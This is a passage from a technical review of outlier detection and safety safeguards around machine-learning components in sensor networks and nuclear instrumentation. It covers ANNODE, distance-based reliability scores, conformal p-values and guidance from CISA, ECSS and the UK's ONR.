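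| | A jumps alone | All three jump |
|---|---|---|
| Latest readings of B and C | 2.00 m and 2.01 m | 2.58 m and 2.61 m |
| Prediction from A's past | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Prediction from B and C | 2.00 m | 2.59 m |
| Prediction from all three | 2.00 m | 2.35 m |
| Decision | Fault, replace with 2.00 m | Accept 2.60 m |

In the second case, nothing in A's own history pointed to a rise, but the readings from B and C make 2.60 m plausible.

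Agreement among gauges is strong evidence of a real event if the gauges fail independently. If each of three gauges has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false jump in any given hour, the chance that all three jump falsely in the same hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If the chance of a flood that raises all three in that hour is 1 in 10,000, a joint jump is 100,000 times more likely to come from a flood than from three separate faults.

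This example assumes that the flood reaches all the gauges at about the same time, but a sudden wave, for example from a dam release, reaches them one after another. If gauge A is 3.6 km upstream of B and the wave moves at 1 m/s, A reads high for an hour before B does. ANNODE might reject A's correct readings throughout that hour, because it puts each replacement value into the history that the networks use for their next predictions. A's recorded level would stay at 2.00 m. When the wave reaches B, the networks would compare B with C, which still correctly reads 2.00 m, and with the false 2.00 m recorded for A. ANNODE could then reject the flood at one gauge after another.

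Networks trained on records of such waves could learn the delay, but a year of data may contain few or none. Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping the original readings and raising a provisional alarm at the first jump. If the next gauge rises after the expected travel time, the software can restore the rejected readings.

### Sensors that agree and are wrong

Agreement between gauges is weaker evidence of a real event if they share a power supply. Suppose that in any given hour there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of a voltage dip that makes all three gauges jump. A flood is then only twice as likely as a dip to explain a joint jump, so one joint jump in three is false. Adding more gauges on the same supply would not help. *Design of transient sensor anomaly detection machine learning algorithm* mentions a similar case, in which sunlight affects several motion sensors at once, and notes that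 methods designed for a single failing sensor can hardly handle it.

A common calibration error has the same effect. If a technician adjusts all three gauges to a reference mark that is 30 cm too high, their readings jump together and still agree. ANNODE would treat the jump as an event. Jesus also lists marine growth on the sensors among long-lasting events. If growth distorts every sensor in the same way, the software may accept the incorrect readings.

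An attacker can deliberately make the readings agree. In the networks that Jesus considers, all readings pass through one gateway, which he assumes always works correctly. An intruder who controls it could add 60 cm to every gauge reading to fake a flood, or keep all the readings near 2.00 m to hide one.

Engineers can look for evidence that does not share these causes, such as a battery-powered gauge, a rain gauge or the dam operator's release schedule. Jesus also tried a virtual sensor, an estimate from a computer model of the river's circulation. For one station, the root-mean-square error of the predictions was 0.25 °C with all the neighbouring stations and 0.32 °C with one of them missing. Replacing the missing station with a virtual sensor gave better predictions than using only the remaining stations. A virtual sensor has no cable or battery to fail, but it depends on the model's input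 data.

### Tests on the Columbia River and in a laboratory

Jesus tested ANNODE on water temperatures from four stations in the estuary of the Columbia River in the United States. The test data cover three months from October 2013, more than three years after the training data. Experts had found 56 outliers in this record, 44 of them at one station. The results for the four stations together depend strongly on the threshold:

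| Threshold | Outliers detected, out of 56 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 56 | 44 |
| 0.998 | 56 | 20 |
| 0.9985 | 49 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 36 | 2 |

He chose 0.9985 because false alarms are especially harmful in early warning systems. At that setting, the miss rate was 12.5%. He chose it after seeing the results on the test data, so the figures for a new record could be worse. Some of the outliers were also easy to detect, such as a temperature reading of 8,000 °C, which any range limit would have caught.

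These results are weaker evidence about how ANNODE handles real events. The experts' list contains sensor faults but no floods or other natural events, so nobody can calculate how many events ANNODE accepted. Four false alarms in three months suggest that it seldom rejects correct readings, but those months may not have included an event sudden enough to test it.

Jesus also compared ANNODE with three other detectors on data from an indoor sensor network at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. He took 150 samples from each of three sensor nodes and replaced 100 of them with artificial outliers, drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to the same samples. He repeated this 15 times. The averages over the three nodes are:

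| Detector | Outliers detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ANNODE | 94.3% | 6.0% |
| Principal component classifier | 95.2% | 6.4% |
| Support vector machine, plane boundary | 96.6% | 34.5% |
| Support vector machine, spherical boundary | 65.1% | 12.4% |

Jesus and colleagues claim in the 2021 article that ANNODE is more accurate than existing methods. In the thesis, however, the principal component classifier did about equally well, and Jesus concludes only that ANNODE performs at least as well as the best of the three. The laboratory test contained no events either. A false alarm rate of 6% would also be too high for most uses, because a sensor that reports every six minutes would cause about 14 false alarms a day.

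### Slow faults

ANNODE rejects a reading only if all three predictions differ from it. It can therefore miss a sensor that drifts slowly, because each reading stays close to the prediction from that sensor's own past readings. It could miss a frozen sensor for the same reason.

For drifts and constant offsets, Jesus therefore leaves out the sensor's own history. He trains seven networks for each sensor, one for every possible combination of its three neighbours. The software reports a fault if all seven predictions differ significantly from more than half of the readings in a time window. A fault in one neighbour does not normally trigger an alarm, because some of the networks do not use that neighbour. The software detects faults with a delay, because enough of the window must first contain bad readings.

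He found no real drifts in the public temperature and salinity data, so he added artificial ones, along with offsets such as a constant 2 °C, to readings from early October 2010. Those days fall within the seven weeks he had used to fit the distributions of normal errors, so the test may have been easier than one on new data.

### What a substitute can hide

When ANNODE rejects a reading, it substitutes the average of the three predictions so that the bad reading doesn't distort later predictions. At the station where the experts had found no outliers, the software flagged one reading with substitution and 16 without it. At another station, which had 11 outliers, it flagged 9 readings with substitution and 24 without. Substituting only the neighbours' prediction worked less well. At the station with 44 outliers, the software flagged 73 readings with this method, compared with 39 when it substituted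 the average.

The substitute value can mislead a learned component that receives it. The networks that produced it learned from normal data, so it usually lies within the normal limits, fits the neighbouring readings and falls inside the component's training domain. Input-assurance rules and statistical detectors further along are therefore unlikely to flag it. If ANNODE wrongly rejects flood readings and passes on only the substitute value, a component that controls floodgates will receive 2.00 m while the river stands at 2.60 m, and the operators will see a steady line on their screens.

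Missing readings create the same risk. *Artificial Neural Networks for Real-Time Data Quality Assurance* (Sousa, Casimiro and Cecílio, 2022) extends ANNODE with a timer for each sensor. If no reading arrives within the usual interval plus an allowance for delay, the software inserts a prediction. The paper describes no limit on how long this can continue, so the software could keep inserting believable values for a dead sensor.

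### Quality flags and a time limit

The software can flag each value as measured, doubtful or substituted. The flag only helps if the learned component uses it, for example by not opening a valve any further while one of its inputs is a substitute. The software should also store the original reading, so an operator can check whether rejecting it was right.

ANNODE calculates a quality score between 0 and 1 for each reading:

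q = [(1 − F₁(e₁)) + (1 − F₂(e₂)) + (1 − F₃(e₃))] / 3

The subscripts refer to the three networks. The software sets q to 0 if it classes the reading as a fault. Correct readings have an average q of only 0.5, because F(e), the share of normal errors smaller than e, also averages 0.5 over them. Accepting only readings with q above 0.9 would reject about 90% of correct readings if the three errors always rose and fell together, and over 99% if they were independent. Engineers therefore have to choose the limit from the scores of known correct readings.

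The score also refers to the original reading, not to the substitute. A substitute needs its own uncertainty, which should grow as time passes without a real measurement. Suppose a forecast of the river level one step ahead has an error with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, and each further step adds an independent error of the same size. After n substitutes in a row, the standard deviation is

σₙ = 0.03 √n

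At one reading every six minutes, this gives a standard deviation of 0.095 m after an hour and 0.23 m after six hours. If the learned component needs the level to within 0.20 m with about 95% confidence, the standard deviation must not exceed about 0.10 m. That allows 11 substitutes, or 66 minutes, after which the software should stop supplying a value and the fallback should take over. This time limit must also be shorter than the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if nothing intervened.

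Predictions from neighbouring sensors can stay accurate for longer because they use new measurements. They still depend on the usual relation between the sensors, which may change if, say, debris blocks the channel between two gauges. A prediction from the sensor's own past uses no new measurements while readings are being substituted. After 60 substitutes in a row, all of this network's inputs would be substitutes.

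### From monitoring to closed-loop control

Speed is one obstacle to using such a method in a control loop. *Dependable Outlier Detection in Harsh Environments Monitoring Systems* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2018) criticises existing methods as either not sensitive enough to separate faults from events or too slow for the systems that depend on them. The version by Sousa and colleagues took about 50 milliseconds per reading on average and at most 165, which is fast enough for many temperature and level loops. They also planned to use it to detect electric arcs in power cabinets, which requires a response within a few milliseconds, and expected to need more powerful hardware. An arc looks like an outlier in the data, but the system has to report it. Their published test used only predictions from a single sensor's past readings, so it did not examine whether neighbouring sensors help to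 separate faults from events.

Feedback is a more basic difficulty, because a controller acts on the false reading and changes the process. Suppose a heated vessel has three thermometers, and the one used for control falsely drops by 10 °C. The controller adds heat, and after a few minutes the other two thermometers show a real rise. Jesus gives a general rule that an event is likely if most of the neighbouring sensors change their behaviour, which would now indicate an event because all three readings have changed. A detector that responds within seconds avoids the problem, since the neighbours have not yet changed. A slower one can still detect the fault because the readings moved in opposite directions, especially if its inputs include the heater's power.

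Substitution is also more dangerous in a control loop than in a monitoring network, where a wrong substitute does no harm until a person or another system acts on it. If the substitute stays close to the set point, the controller has almost no difference to correct and stops responding to the real temperature. A failure of the cooling water could then go uncorrected, unless the substitute draws on other sensors that show the temperature rise.

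The success on the Columbia River therefore does not carry over to closed-loop control without new tests. In recent work on the SWaT water treatment plant, Zhu and colleagues (2025) and Ozbek and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors separate attacks from normal operation, not sensor faults from real upsets. A suitable test would include both sensor faults and real upsets while the controller is running. It would also count rejected upsets separately from other false alarms, because they may barely change the overall rate. Each Columbia River station supplied more than 20,000 readings in three months, so wrongly rejecting ten readings at the start of a flood would raise a station's false alarm rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

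## Measuring distance from the training data in nuclear plant instrumentation

Nuclear plants have few accidents and equipment failures for a model to learn from. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, give limited operating experience as one reason the reliability of digital instrumentation is hard to quantify. Developers therefore use mostly simulated accidents to train learned components meant to help operators during an accident, and any error in the simulator becomes part of the training data.

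Records from real plants also go out of date. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) describes a model that predicts the readings of neutron detectors in a reactor core, trained on data from four fuel cycles of a working plant. According to the paper, a new fuel design or another way of controlling the reaction could change the data substantially. A refuelling can therefore produce outlier inputs even when every instrument works.

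Plant owners also have to satisfy a regulator. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how condition monitoring, partly with machine learning, could help plants meet requirements for regularly testing equipment in service. If an estimate replaces a physical test, average accuracy during development is weak evidence, because the owner needs a reason to trust the estimate for a particular pump on a particular day. The need is greater when nobody can measure the estimated quantity, such as the temperature at the centre of a fuel rod, where there is hardly any room for a thermocouple and no laboratory result will later reveal an error.

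### A score based on the nearest training records

Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models Integrated in Instrumentation*, proposed a score for each prediction at run time. The software compares the current input, together with the model's prediction for it, with the records in the training data. If similar records exist, the system uses the prediction. Otherwise it rejects the prediction and turns to a fallback. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, developed the method further. Their version has three steps:

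D(x′, x) = √[(x′ − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − x)]

K(x′, x) = exp(−2D)

r = Q × (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N) / N

- x′ is the current input and the model's prediction, and x is a training record with its true output.
- V is a diagonal matrix with one entry for each quantity, βᵢ = ℓᵢ² / (ln L)². Engineers choose the interpolation length ℓᵢ, which is the width of the zone around a record where they consider interpolation credible. L is the value of K at the edge of this zone, normally 0.2.
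- N is the number of nearby records that must support a prediction.
- Q is a single figure for the model's performance on its training data, such as the F1 score.

The first step looks like the Mahalanobis distance, but V contains lengths that engineers choose rather than the variances and correlations of the data. The method accounts for correlations through the training records. If temperature and pressure always rise together in those records, none of them combines a high temperature with a low pressure, so a reading that does is far from all of them.

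When all the lengths equal ℓ, the second step reduces to K = 0.2^(2d/ℓ), where d is the straight-line distance. In the following example, the lengths are 20 kg/s for flow and 20 °C for both temperatures, N is 3, and the readings are invented:

| | Core flow (kg/s) | Coolant temperature (°C) | Fuel temperature (°C) | d | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current input and prediction | 400 | 520 | 650 | | |
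| Record A | 401 | 520 | 650 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Record B | 399 | 522 | 652 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Record C | 398 | 524 | 654 | 6 | 0.38 |

The average of K is 0.62. With Q = 0.95, r is 0.59, and the system accepts the prediction if the threshold is 0.5. If the lengths are 5 instead of 20, the three values of K fall to 0.53, 0.14 and 0.02. Their average is 0.23, so the system rejects the same prediction.

The method compares the output as well as the inputs, so it can also catch some errors inside the training domain. If the network had predicted 680 °C from the same two readings, these three records would give an average K of only about 0.01.

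Requiring several nearby records protects against a single bad one, but the protection is weaker when the records come from a time series. Shorthill and colleagues' simulation stores a record every tenth of a second, so the three nearest records may be successive moments from the same simulated accident. Engineers could require the N records to come from different accidents.

### Setting the lengths and the threshold

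Shorthill and colleagues call their threshold of 0.5 arbitrary and leave it to be chosen for each application. They describe it as accepting predictions that lie, on average, within 50% of the interpolation length, but their default formula is stricter. If only one quantity differs from the records, K reaches 0.5 at about 22% of the interpolation length. They also offer other curves for K, including a bell-shaped one that raises this limit to 33% and a flat one that raises it to 50%. A threshold copied from one project to another can therefore allow a quite different distance if the projects use different curves.

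Engineers choose the lengths by trying many combinations on data with known outputs. They judge each combination by its peril, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, and its degradation, the share of correct predictions that the system rejects. In Chen and colleagues' search, the best lengths for the two inputs were the same whichever measure they minimised, and only the length for the predicted temperature changed. With the shortest, 0.064 on a normalised scale, the system accepted no wrong predictions but rejected 10.5% of the correct ones. With the longest, 0.113, it rejected no correct predictions, but 11.6% of those it accepted were wrong.

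A peril of zero during the search does not guarantee zero in operation, because the search leaves no margin for new data. Shorthill and colleagues suggest using lengths slightly shorter than the best ones found. Engineers would still need separate data to measure how much margin this adds.

### A failing pump in a simulated reactor

Both versions of the method were tested on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a former US reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Two pumps move the sodium through the core. In the simulated accident, one pump slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. An experimental control system recommends actions to operators. It includes a neural network that estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from the total sodium flow and the temperature of the sodium above the core.

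The network is built for a particular problem. Chen, Lin and Dinh (2022) consider it infeasible for one model to handle all the tasks that reactor accidents present, so they combine specialized models. Each model has its own training domain, and the control system has to detect when plant conditions fall outside it.

For the 2023 test, Chen and colleagues trained a deliberately poor network on accidents in which the failing pump kept at least 51.6% of its speed. They then tested the score on other records from the same range and on a more severe scenario, which they had left out of training. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature. The percentages for wrong predictions accepted are calculated from their counts:

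| | Familiar scenario | More severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Final speed of the failing pump | 51.6–100% | 0–38.7% |
| Predictions | 19,475 | 14,535 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 635 of 4,719 (13%) | 400 of 3,887 (10%) |
| Correct predictions rejected | 931 of 14,756 (6%) | 3,783 of 10,648 (36%) |
| Wrong predictions among those accepted | 4.4% | 5.5% |

Without the score, 24% of the predictions in the familiar scenario and 27% in the severe one would have been wrong, so the filter removed most of the errors in both. In the severe scenario, however, the system rejected half of all predictions, and slightly more than half of those were correct. A fallback would therefore have had to take over far more often than the network's errors required.

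Operators could use the score r to rank predictions, but a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that the prediction is correct. Shorthill and colleagues call r an "instantaneous success rate", yet in the severe scenario 52% of the predictions that scored below 0.5 were correct.

A poor network makes many large errors that the score can detect. A well-trained one would make fewer, and the remaining errors might be harder to detect. The test also used simulated readings with only two inputs. The method suits only models without memory, because a recurrent network also uses earlier readings and can therefore give different outputs for the same current reading.

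Shorthill and colleagues' later test data include accidents with fuel temperatures up to 728 °C, while the training data end at 698 °C. A correct prediction of 728 °C is at least 30 °C from every training record, so its score would be below 0.01 even with a length of 20 °C. The system therefore has to reject the network's output in the hottest phase of such an accident, however accurate it is. That is a defensible choice, but the fallback must then handle this phase without the estimate.

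### Reconstruction error, disagreement and p-values

Besides distance scores, autoencoders can also help recognise unfamiliar inputs. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the readings. After training on normal data, it usually reconstructs similar data well, so a large error suggests an outlier. Suppose two pumps always ran at the same flow, between 200 and 240 kg/s, and a linear autoencoder compresses the two flows into their average. If the pumps run at 200 and 240 kg/s, it reconstructs both flows as 220, and the squared error is 20² + 20² = 800. If both run at 100 kg/s, it reconstructs them perfectly, although no training record has such a low flow. An autoencoder can therefore detect a broken relation between sensors but miss a plant state far outside the training range, whereas a distance score detects both.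 The autoencoder has the advantage of needing no stored training records during operation, but it does not check the learned component's output. It can also lose much of its accuracy when the training data contain attack records, as Ozbek and colleagues found on SWaT.

Disagreement within an ensemble is closer to a measure of the model's own uncertainty. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023) tested it on the same simulated reactor in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins for Autonomous Control*. They built two ensembles of ten recurrent networks each and, like Luo and colleagues, measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the predictions. With limits taken from the training data, one ensemble let through 978 of 8,129 wrong predictions, a higher share than the other. After tuning, the same ensemble performed better than the other, letting through 3 of 5,805 wrong predictions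 and rejecting 86 of 5,773 correct ones. The totals changed because tuning also changed the threshold above which an error made a prediction count as wrong, to 1.5 °C. Wang and colleagues tuned both limits on the data they used for the evaluation, so the tuned results are too optimistic for a new plant. The best limit on disagreement was also far above any disagreement on the training data, so an engineer without records of unfamiliar accidents could not have found it.

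Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that needs only one network and less computation. As Wu explains in *UQ of ML to establish AI Trustworthiness in NE Applications*, it switches off random parts of the network for each prediction, and the spread of repeated predictions indicates the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues applied this to a simpler network and took both limits from the training data. The method let through 125 of 6,376 wrong predictions and rejected 197 of 4,295 correct ones, which is stronger evidence than the tuned result. However, in accidents similar to those in the training data, it caught none of the 79 wrong predictions. These errors were all below 5 °C and did little harm here, but they show that disagreement between predictions can reveal unfamiliar accidents but miss errors in familiar ones.

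Conformal p-values address the choice of threshold. They can use any score that rises as inputs become less familiar, including distance, reconstruction error and disagreement. Engineers first compute the score for n acceptable inputs that they did not use in training. If k of these scores are at least as high as the score of a new input, its p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α. If the new input is acceptable and exchangeable with the other n (every order of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely), the probability of a false alarm is at most α. With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the detector flags a new input when no more than nine of the 999 scores are at least as high as the new input's. The bound holds on average over possible sets of 999 inputs, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can be higher. The bound also doesn't limit the miss rate, since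 even a score that assigns random numbers to inputs would satisfy it.

Successive plant readings violate the exchangeability assumption because each resembles the previous one, so their order matters. At ten readings a second, 999 successive readings cover less than two minutes. If the plant changes its power level the next day, the detector may flag every reading for hours. Engineers can reduce the problem by treating a whole accident as one case and using its highest score. With 99 simulated accidents and α = 0.01, the detector then flags a new accident only if its highest score exceeds those of all 99. If each simulated accident has 2,000 readings, the 198,000 readings provide only 99 cases. Simulated and real accidents may not be exchangeable either, because every simulator differs from its plant.

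### When a nearby record is poor evidence

The distance score depends on an assumption that Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023) state in *Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions*: a well-trained network typically performs about as well near a training record as it does on the record itself. A simple inequality shows when this is justified. Let f be the network's output and y the true value. If f changes by at most a per unit of input and y by at most b, then

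|f(x′) − y(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − y(x)| + (a + b) |x′ − x|

Suppose the network's prediction must be within 10 °C of the true temperature. It is within 2 °C at a training record, and both the prediction and the true temperature change by at most 1 °C per kg/s of flow. For an input 3 kg/s away, the error is at most 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 °C. At 5 kg/s, the bound is 12 °C, which exceeds the requirement. Engineers who know these slopes could calculate the maximum distance, here 4 kg/s, instead of searching for an interpolation length by trial and error.

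The first term on the right varies across the training domain, because a network may be accurate in steady operation and inaccurate during fast changes. The factor Q does not capture this because it is the same for every prediction. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) mentions estimating confidence from the model's errors on neighbouring records instead, but notes that this does not account for a shift in the data. Engineers could use both methods, checking the distance to confirm that neighbours exist and the model's errors on those neighbours to see how accurate it was there.

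The inequality gives no protection when the true value can jump. *A Deep Learning-Based Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Nuclear Safety-Grade* (Park, Chae and Kim, 2026) describes electronic input cards in reactor protection systems that abruptly stop working once an internal margin runs out. Because nobody can observe a card's state from outside, two cards might give the same readings while one is sound and the other is about to fail, and a distance score based on those readings could not separate them.

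A process can also change with little effect on the sensors. Suppose a core has 100 equal fuel assemblies, a total flow of 400 kg/s and a coolant temperature rise of 100 °C, and debris halves the flow through one assembly. If the power and the other flows stay the same, the total flow drops to 398 kg/s. The coolant leaving that assembly is 100 °C hotter than before, but after mixing, the coolant above the core is only 0.5 °C warmer. With interpolation lengths of 20, the score stays around 0.7 as long as the network's prediction hardly changes, so the system would accept an estimate that may be about 100 °C too low.

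New fuel that conducts heat less well could have the same effect, because the flow and coolant temperature would match old records while the centre of the fuel was hotter. No detector that uses only these inputs can detect the difference, whether it measures distance, reconstruction error or disagreement. The plant needs another safeguard, such as a thermometer at each assembly's outlet or a rule that suspends the component after a change of fuel. *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024), a later study of the same control system, treats data coverage as only one part of a wider evaluation.

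A large distance from the training data can also be misleading, because the network may still be right. In the severe scenario, Chen and colleagues' method rejected 3,783 correct predictions as having too little support in the training data. Some correct predictions of this kind have a physical explanation. For example, at a fixed temperature rise, the heat a coolant carries is proportional to its flow, so a linear model fitted between 300 and 400 kg/s would still be right at 200 kg/s.

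Other successes are accidental. In Wang and colleagues' most unfamiliar test, where the second pump did not speed up, the network with dropout made 186 accurate predictions, and the detector rejected 98 of them. The predicted temperatures matched the simulated ones only at some moments and did not follow their trend. Rejecting these predictions was reasonable, although the rejections count as false alarms. To tell the two kinds of success apart, engineers need to check whether a prediction stays accurate throughout an accident and whether physics explains why.

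### Too many inputs

Chen and colleagues tested their method with only three quantities, two inputs and one output, and noted that many training sets have ten or more inputs. Every additional input adds to the distance, even if it has no influence on the output. Suppose each quantity differs from the nearest record by a tenth of its interpolation length. With three quantities, K is 0.57, and the system accepts the prediction. If the method used all 14 measurements from the reactor simulation as well as the prediction, K would fall to 0.29, and the system would reject the prediction even though each quantity was just as close to the nearest record.

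A large number of irrelevant inputs also makes all records look about equally distant. For two random records with k independent, normally distributed inputs, the squared distance has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), which is 100% for two inputs and 10% for 200. With many inputs, the nearest record is hardly nearer than the others, and ordinary differences in the other inputs can hide an important difference in one.

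Engineers can give less relevant inputs a longer interpolation length. If the 12 extra measurements in the example had lengths five times as long, K would recover to 0.55. Manavi, Chen and Paglioni (2024), in *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions*, propose using each input's variance in the distance calculation. This prevents a sensor with a wide range from dominating the distance, but an irrelevant sensor still counts as much as a relevant one because both vary by the same amount after scaling.

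Shorthill and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only the two inputs that correlated most strongly with the fuel temperature. This suits the network, but a measurement that adds little to its accuracy in familiar accidents may be the only one that reveals an unfamiliar accident. For example, the outlet temperature of a single fuel assembly would show the blockage that is not visible in the two selected inputs. Engineers can leave such a measurement out of the distance score and still check it with a separate input-assurance rule, such as a limit on how much one assembly's outlet temperature may differ from its neighbours'.

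## What safety and security authorities require around a learned component

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work, with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is voluntary for owners of critical infrastructure.

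Much of it is general advice, such as considering whether an established technology would do the job before buying a learned component. Some passages name actions that an engineer can check:

| Subject | Specific action | What the operator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Use plant operators' knowledge to build the datasets, and include the AI in the data integrity programme | Which rare plant states the data must cover |
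| Drift | Log inputs and outputs, and set operating bounds that reveal drift | How large a change counts as drift |
| Manipulated inputs | Add false training records and deliberately misleading inputs to the list of threats, and test with simulated attacks | Which attacks to simulate and what result is acceptable |
| Testing | Test on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, before testing in the plant | How much testing is enough |
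| Human oversight | Limit active control without a person in the loop, and build in points where a person can intervene | Which settings need approval |
| Reverting | Set thresholds for returning to control without AI | The thresholds and the time allowed |

CISA attributes drift to new data that the original training data do not represent, so a model that drifts is gradually receiving outlier inputs. CISA's recommended remedies include updating the model with new plant data. Each update changes the training domain, so engineers have to repeat the tests and reconsider the thresholds.

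CISA also asks operators to list every AI component and every component that relies on one. When operators suspend an AI component, the list shows which other components lose an input. This would help with chains of learned components, which Japan's checklist does not specifically cover.

### Alarms, approvals and one-way data

In an example of a component that recommends maintenance, CISA suggests a statistical check for outliers in the predicted downtime. Because the check covers only the output, it would miss a false vibration reading that leads to an ordinary prediction. The input log would help engineers find that reading only afterwards. CISA also recommends training staff to check outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

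Operators should also know how many false alarms and misses to expect, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of true alarms. Suppose a detector checks a set of readings every minute, or 525,600 times a year, and outlier inputs are present in 60 of those minutes. With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags 54 minutes correctly and about 526 wrongly, so 91% of the flagged minutes are false alarms. For half of the flagged minutes to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

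CISA sets no numerical limit on false alarms. Its fictional assessment of a generator-maintenance system limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

The advice on human oversight is most useful when combined with the process safety time. CISA warns that problems with a component in active control can escalate before operators notice them. If a vessel would reach a dangerous temperature three minutes after a wrong setting, and an operator needs five minutes to notice and respond, the response would come too late. Either the operator has to approve settings before they are applied, or an automatic limit has to block dangerous ones.

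Another recommendation is to send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access back into it. This suits a component that predicts maintenance needs, but learned controllers such as those at Kawasaki and Yokkaichi must send settings back to the plant, so their operators also have to protect that return path.

### The signal path through a safety cage

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) *Machine learning handbook* (2024) describes in more detail how to surround a learned component with conventional safeguards. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. The handbook supports the space standards but is not a standard itself, and it excludes software in the highest criticality category.

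A safety cage is a set of rules, with the software or hardware that enforces them, meant to block every path to a catastrophic state. Designers begin with a failure modes and effects analysis, listing how each part could fail and what would follow. For a learned component, the list includes missing input data, a wrong value from an earlier processing step and a value out of range. For each serious failure, the designers then choose either an inhibition, which prevents a change, such as by keeping a valve closed, or an action, which forces a change, such as by closing an open valve.

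ECSS offers several building blocks instead of one fixed design. In a cage that uses most of them, a signal travels as follows:

1. The sensors send their readings to the learned component's input checks and to a conventional algorithm that calculates the same quantity in parallel.
2. Before the learned component, fixed rules can reject invalid readings, and a distribution check compares the readings with the data the model has seen before.
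3. The learned component calculates its output.
4. After it, further rules block forbidden outputs, and the software compares the output with the conventional algorithm's result.
5. A gate uses the results of these checks to decide which of the two outputs goes to the actuator.
6. If the cage finds a violation, the gate blocks the learned output or switches to the conventional one. The software can also raise an alarm, and it logs the inputs and outputs of both the learned component and the cage.

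The distribution check in step 2 and the switch to the conventional algorithm form an outlier mechanism, while the rules in step 4 are an external safety mechanism.

### A cage around a water heater

An invented example shows what the different checks can catch. A learned component sets the power of a heater that warms a flow of 2 kg/s from 20 °C to 60 °C. The conventional algorithm calculates the power from the heat capacity of water, 4.18 kJ per kilogram and degree:

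P = 2 × 4.18 × (60 − 20) ≈ 334 kW

The gate accepts the learned output if it is within 10% of this figure and below 500 kW. If an unfamiliar input causes the learned component to output 420 kW, that value is below the 500 kW limit but fails the 10% comparison, so the heater receives 334 kW.

Suppose the inlet thermometer falsely reads 5 °C, a normal winter value. The conventional algorithm calculates 2 × 4.18 × 55 ≈ 460 kW. If the learned component also outputs about 460 kW, the gate accepts it, and the water leaves the heater at 75 °C instead of 60 °C. The distribution check doesn't catch the false reading either if the training data include winter operation.

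The two algorithms are different, but both use the same inlet thermometer. ECSS suggests redundant sensors or a different type of sensor for such cases. Here, a second inlet thermometer would reveal the fault, and an independent cut-out on the outlet temperature would limit the harm even if nobody found the cause.

### Choosing which result to trust

In the handbook's main example, a learned component estimates a spacecraft's height above the Moon. If the estimate is too high, the engines fire too late and the craft crashes. An estimate that is too low wastes fuel, but the craft may still land. The conventional estimate is less precise but more predictable, so a referee function can give it more weight as the craft approaches the surface. A plant could similarly give a conventional calculation more weight as a reactor's temperature approaches its limit.

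During a rendezvous in orbit, a Kalman filter uses the spacecraft's motion to predict upper and lower bounds on the distance to the target. If the learned component's estimate falls outside these bounds, the spacecraft can rely on its other sensors or move away to avoid a collision. The bounds only have to be narrow enough to exclude dangerous errors, so the cage doesn't require the exact distance.

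ECSS advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a learned safeguard could add its own failure modes. By this standard, range rules and mass balances suit a safety cage better than autoencoders or ensembles. The distance score tested for nuclear instrumentation is a borderline case because its formula is fixed but its settings are fitted to data.

If a cage's limits are too tight, it discards much of the learned component's benefit, and if they are too loose, it lets harmful outputs through. Switching to the backup can also take the system through unsafe intermediate states, even when the start and end states are known. For software in the second-highest criticality category, ECSS suggests hardware in which the learned component and the cage share as little of the power supply, memory and data connections as possible.

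Developers can also train the model to avoid outputs that the cage would block, by adding a penalty for outputs near the limits. The cage then intervenes less often, but few interventions become weaker evidence that the outputs are right, because a model trained to stay inside the limits can still be wrong there.

### Advice to the UK nuclear regulator

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has published two reports by Adelard, a safety consultancy. The reports are advice to the regulator, not requirements for plants. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) proposes keeping familiar safeguards, including a simple, trusted monitor that detects when a system is close to an unsafe state. Such a monitor reduces how much engineers must trust the learned component, but it moves part of the burden of proof from development to operation.

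Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) examines three types of monitor. Environment monitors check the inputs and operating conditions, health monitors check the model's internal state or confidence, and behaviour monitors check the outputs.

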